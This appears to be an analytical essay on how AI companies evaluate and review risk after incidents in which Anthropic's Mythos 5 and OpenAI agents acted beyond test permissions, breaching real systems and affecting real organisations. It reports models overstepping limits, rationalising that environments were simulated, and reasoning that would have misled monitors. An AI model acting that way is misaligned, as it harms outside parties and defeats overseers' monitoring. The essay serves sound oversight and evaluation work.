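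Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that the company should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

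Better test environments would have prevented those four incidents, but they don't remove the underlying problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

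Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests, which had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company has since added one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but in every harmful run the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so the figures are an uncertain guide to real use.

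Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports some human mistakes. It says that the company's security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

OpenAI had missed warnings too. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the test did not need to stop. The agents breached Hugging Face in July.

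OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also strengthened the isolation of risky work, so a single break-in should not give access to the internet or the rest of its network. Both companies had underestimated the danger of testing a model compared with the danger of releasing it.

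### From "very low" to "low"

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. This was sensible, because when a set of tests has missed something serious, evaluators should trust its other results less, even if they can't find a fault in them.

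In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees that "low" is the better rating but doubts one of the arguments for it. Anthropic relies partly on the claim that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, yet it didn't notice these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic has since built live monitors that reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

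Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic raised its risk estimate, because it gave no probabilities. The estimate rose tenfold if "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, but only doubled if they meant 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Anthropic may also have used the words inconsistently. In June, it wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that alignment risk "remains" low, but in the later card for Claude Opus 5, it said it had assessed Fable 5's risk as very low. A decision record with even a rough numerical estimate would have prevented this confusion.

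### Practising on old cases

Evaluators can also learn from incidents they were not involved in. Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief, devised a training method that Gary Klein later developed under the name ShadowBox. Trainees read a realistic case that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank the possible actions and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same actions and why. The experts only have to do this once, however many people train on the case.

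Klein and Joseph Borders published a test of the method in 2016, using cases about how American soldiers and marines should deal with civilians. Participants who had a few hours of training matched the experts' rankings over 25% more closely than an untrained group did. The test measured agreement on written cases, so it doesn't show that the participants behaved better in the field. Klein also has a company that sells the training.

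Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which could make a good exercise for evaluators. A trainer could pause the transcript at several points and ask trainees whether to let the run continue, what else to check, and what would change their minds. The exercise should also include some harmless transcripts. Otherwise trainees would get a perfect score by stopping every run, and would learn to stop harmless runs at work too.

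The method suits cases with a known answer, such as whether a model cheated or whether a better scaffold raised its score. It is riskier for release judgments, because trainees would be scored against senior evaluators whose accuracy nobody has measured, and they could improve their scores by learning those evaluators' mistakes.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

Even a perfect safety record across past releases provides little information about catastrophic risk. Suppose one evaluator thinks each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 1%. The probability that twenty releases all pass safely is 0.999^20, or about 98%, under the first estimate and 0.99^20, or about 82%, under the second. Twenty safe releases therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2.

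Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would now give the lower one a 55% chance of being right. About 250 safe releases would favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten. A single catastrophe would favour the higher one by the same factor, but only after the harm had occurred.

Brier scores don't help here. After twenty safe releases, the evaluator who said 1% would have a score of 0.0001 and the one who said 0.1% a score of 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one estimate is ten times the other. The calculation also assumes that every release carries the same risk. Because models are becoming more capable, a safe record with older ones is even weaker evidence about the next one.

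Evaluators can get more feedback by predicting each step that might lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous, monitors to miss it, and staff to fail to stop it in time. If each step has an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. Incidents and drills happen often enough to test the estimate for each step.

But the steps may not be independent. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions would also have fooled a monitor. If monitors miss half of the attempts that involve such reasoning, the overall chance in this example rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A company that measured how well its monitors caught ordinary misbehaviour could easily overlook this increase.

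### Judging a decision without a clear outcome

When an outcome is uninformative, reviewers can examine how the company reached its decision. Besides making the checks an auditor would, they can ask whether any test result could have changed the decision. In experiments published by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates in 1996, people made better probability judgments when they expected to explain their method than when they expected to answer for their results.

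METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is one such review. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could not have learned from the absence of a disaster that part of its judgment was in doubt.

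A careful process can still produce a wrong answer, as NASA's reviews did before the Challenger launch. Reviewers who check only the paperwork may also encourage evaluators to write tidy records instead of finding problems. Companies should therefore score predictions wherever they can, and rely on process reviews mainly for judgments they can't score.

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision fairly. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured. The descriptions were identical except that some said the injury was temporary and others said it was permanent. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate less often, by 31 percentage points, when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one in the description.

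A company could reduce this bias by giving reviewers the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, without the outcome. It should mix decisions that turned out badly with others that didn't, so that reviewers can't guess the outcome from the request for a review.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June would be a good case to review. Letting the test continue looks like an obvious mistake now, and Axios quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". To judge the on-call staff fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts they received, how many of those were harmless, and whether anyone had told them what the other team saw a month earlier. If nobody had, OpenAI would gain more by getting such reports to on-call staff than by finding people with better judgment.
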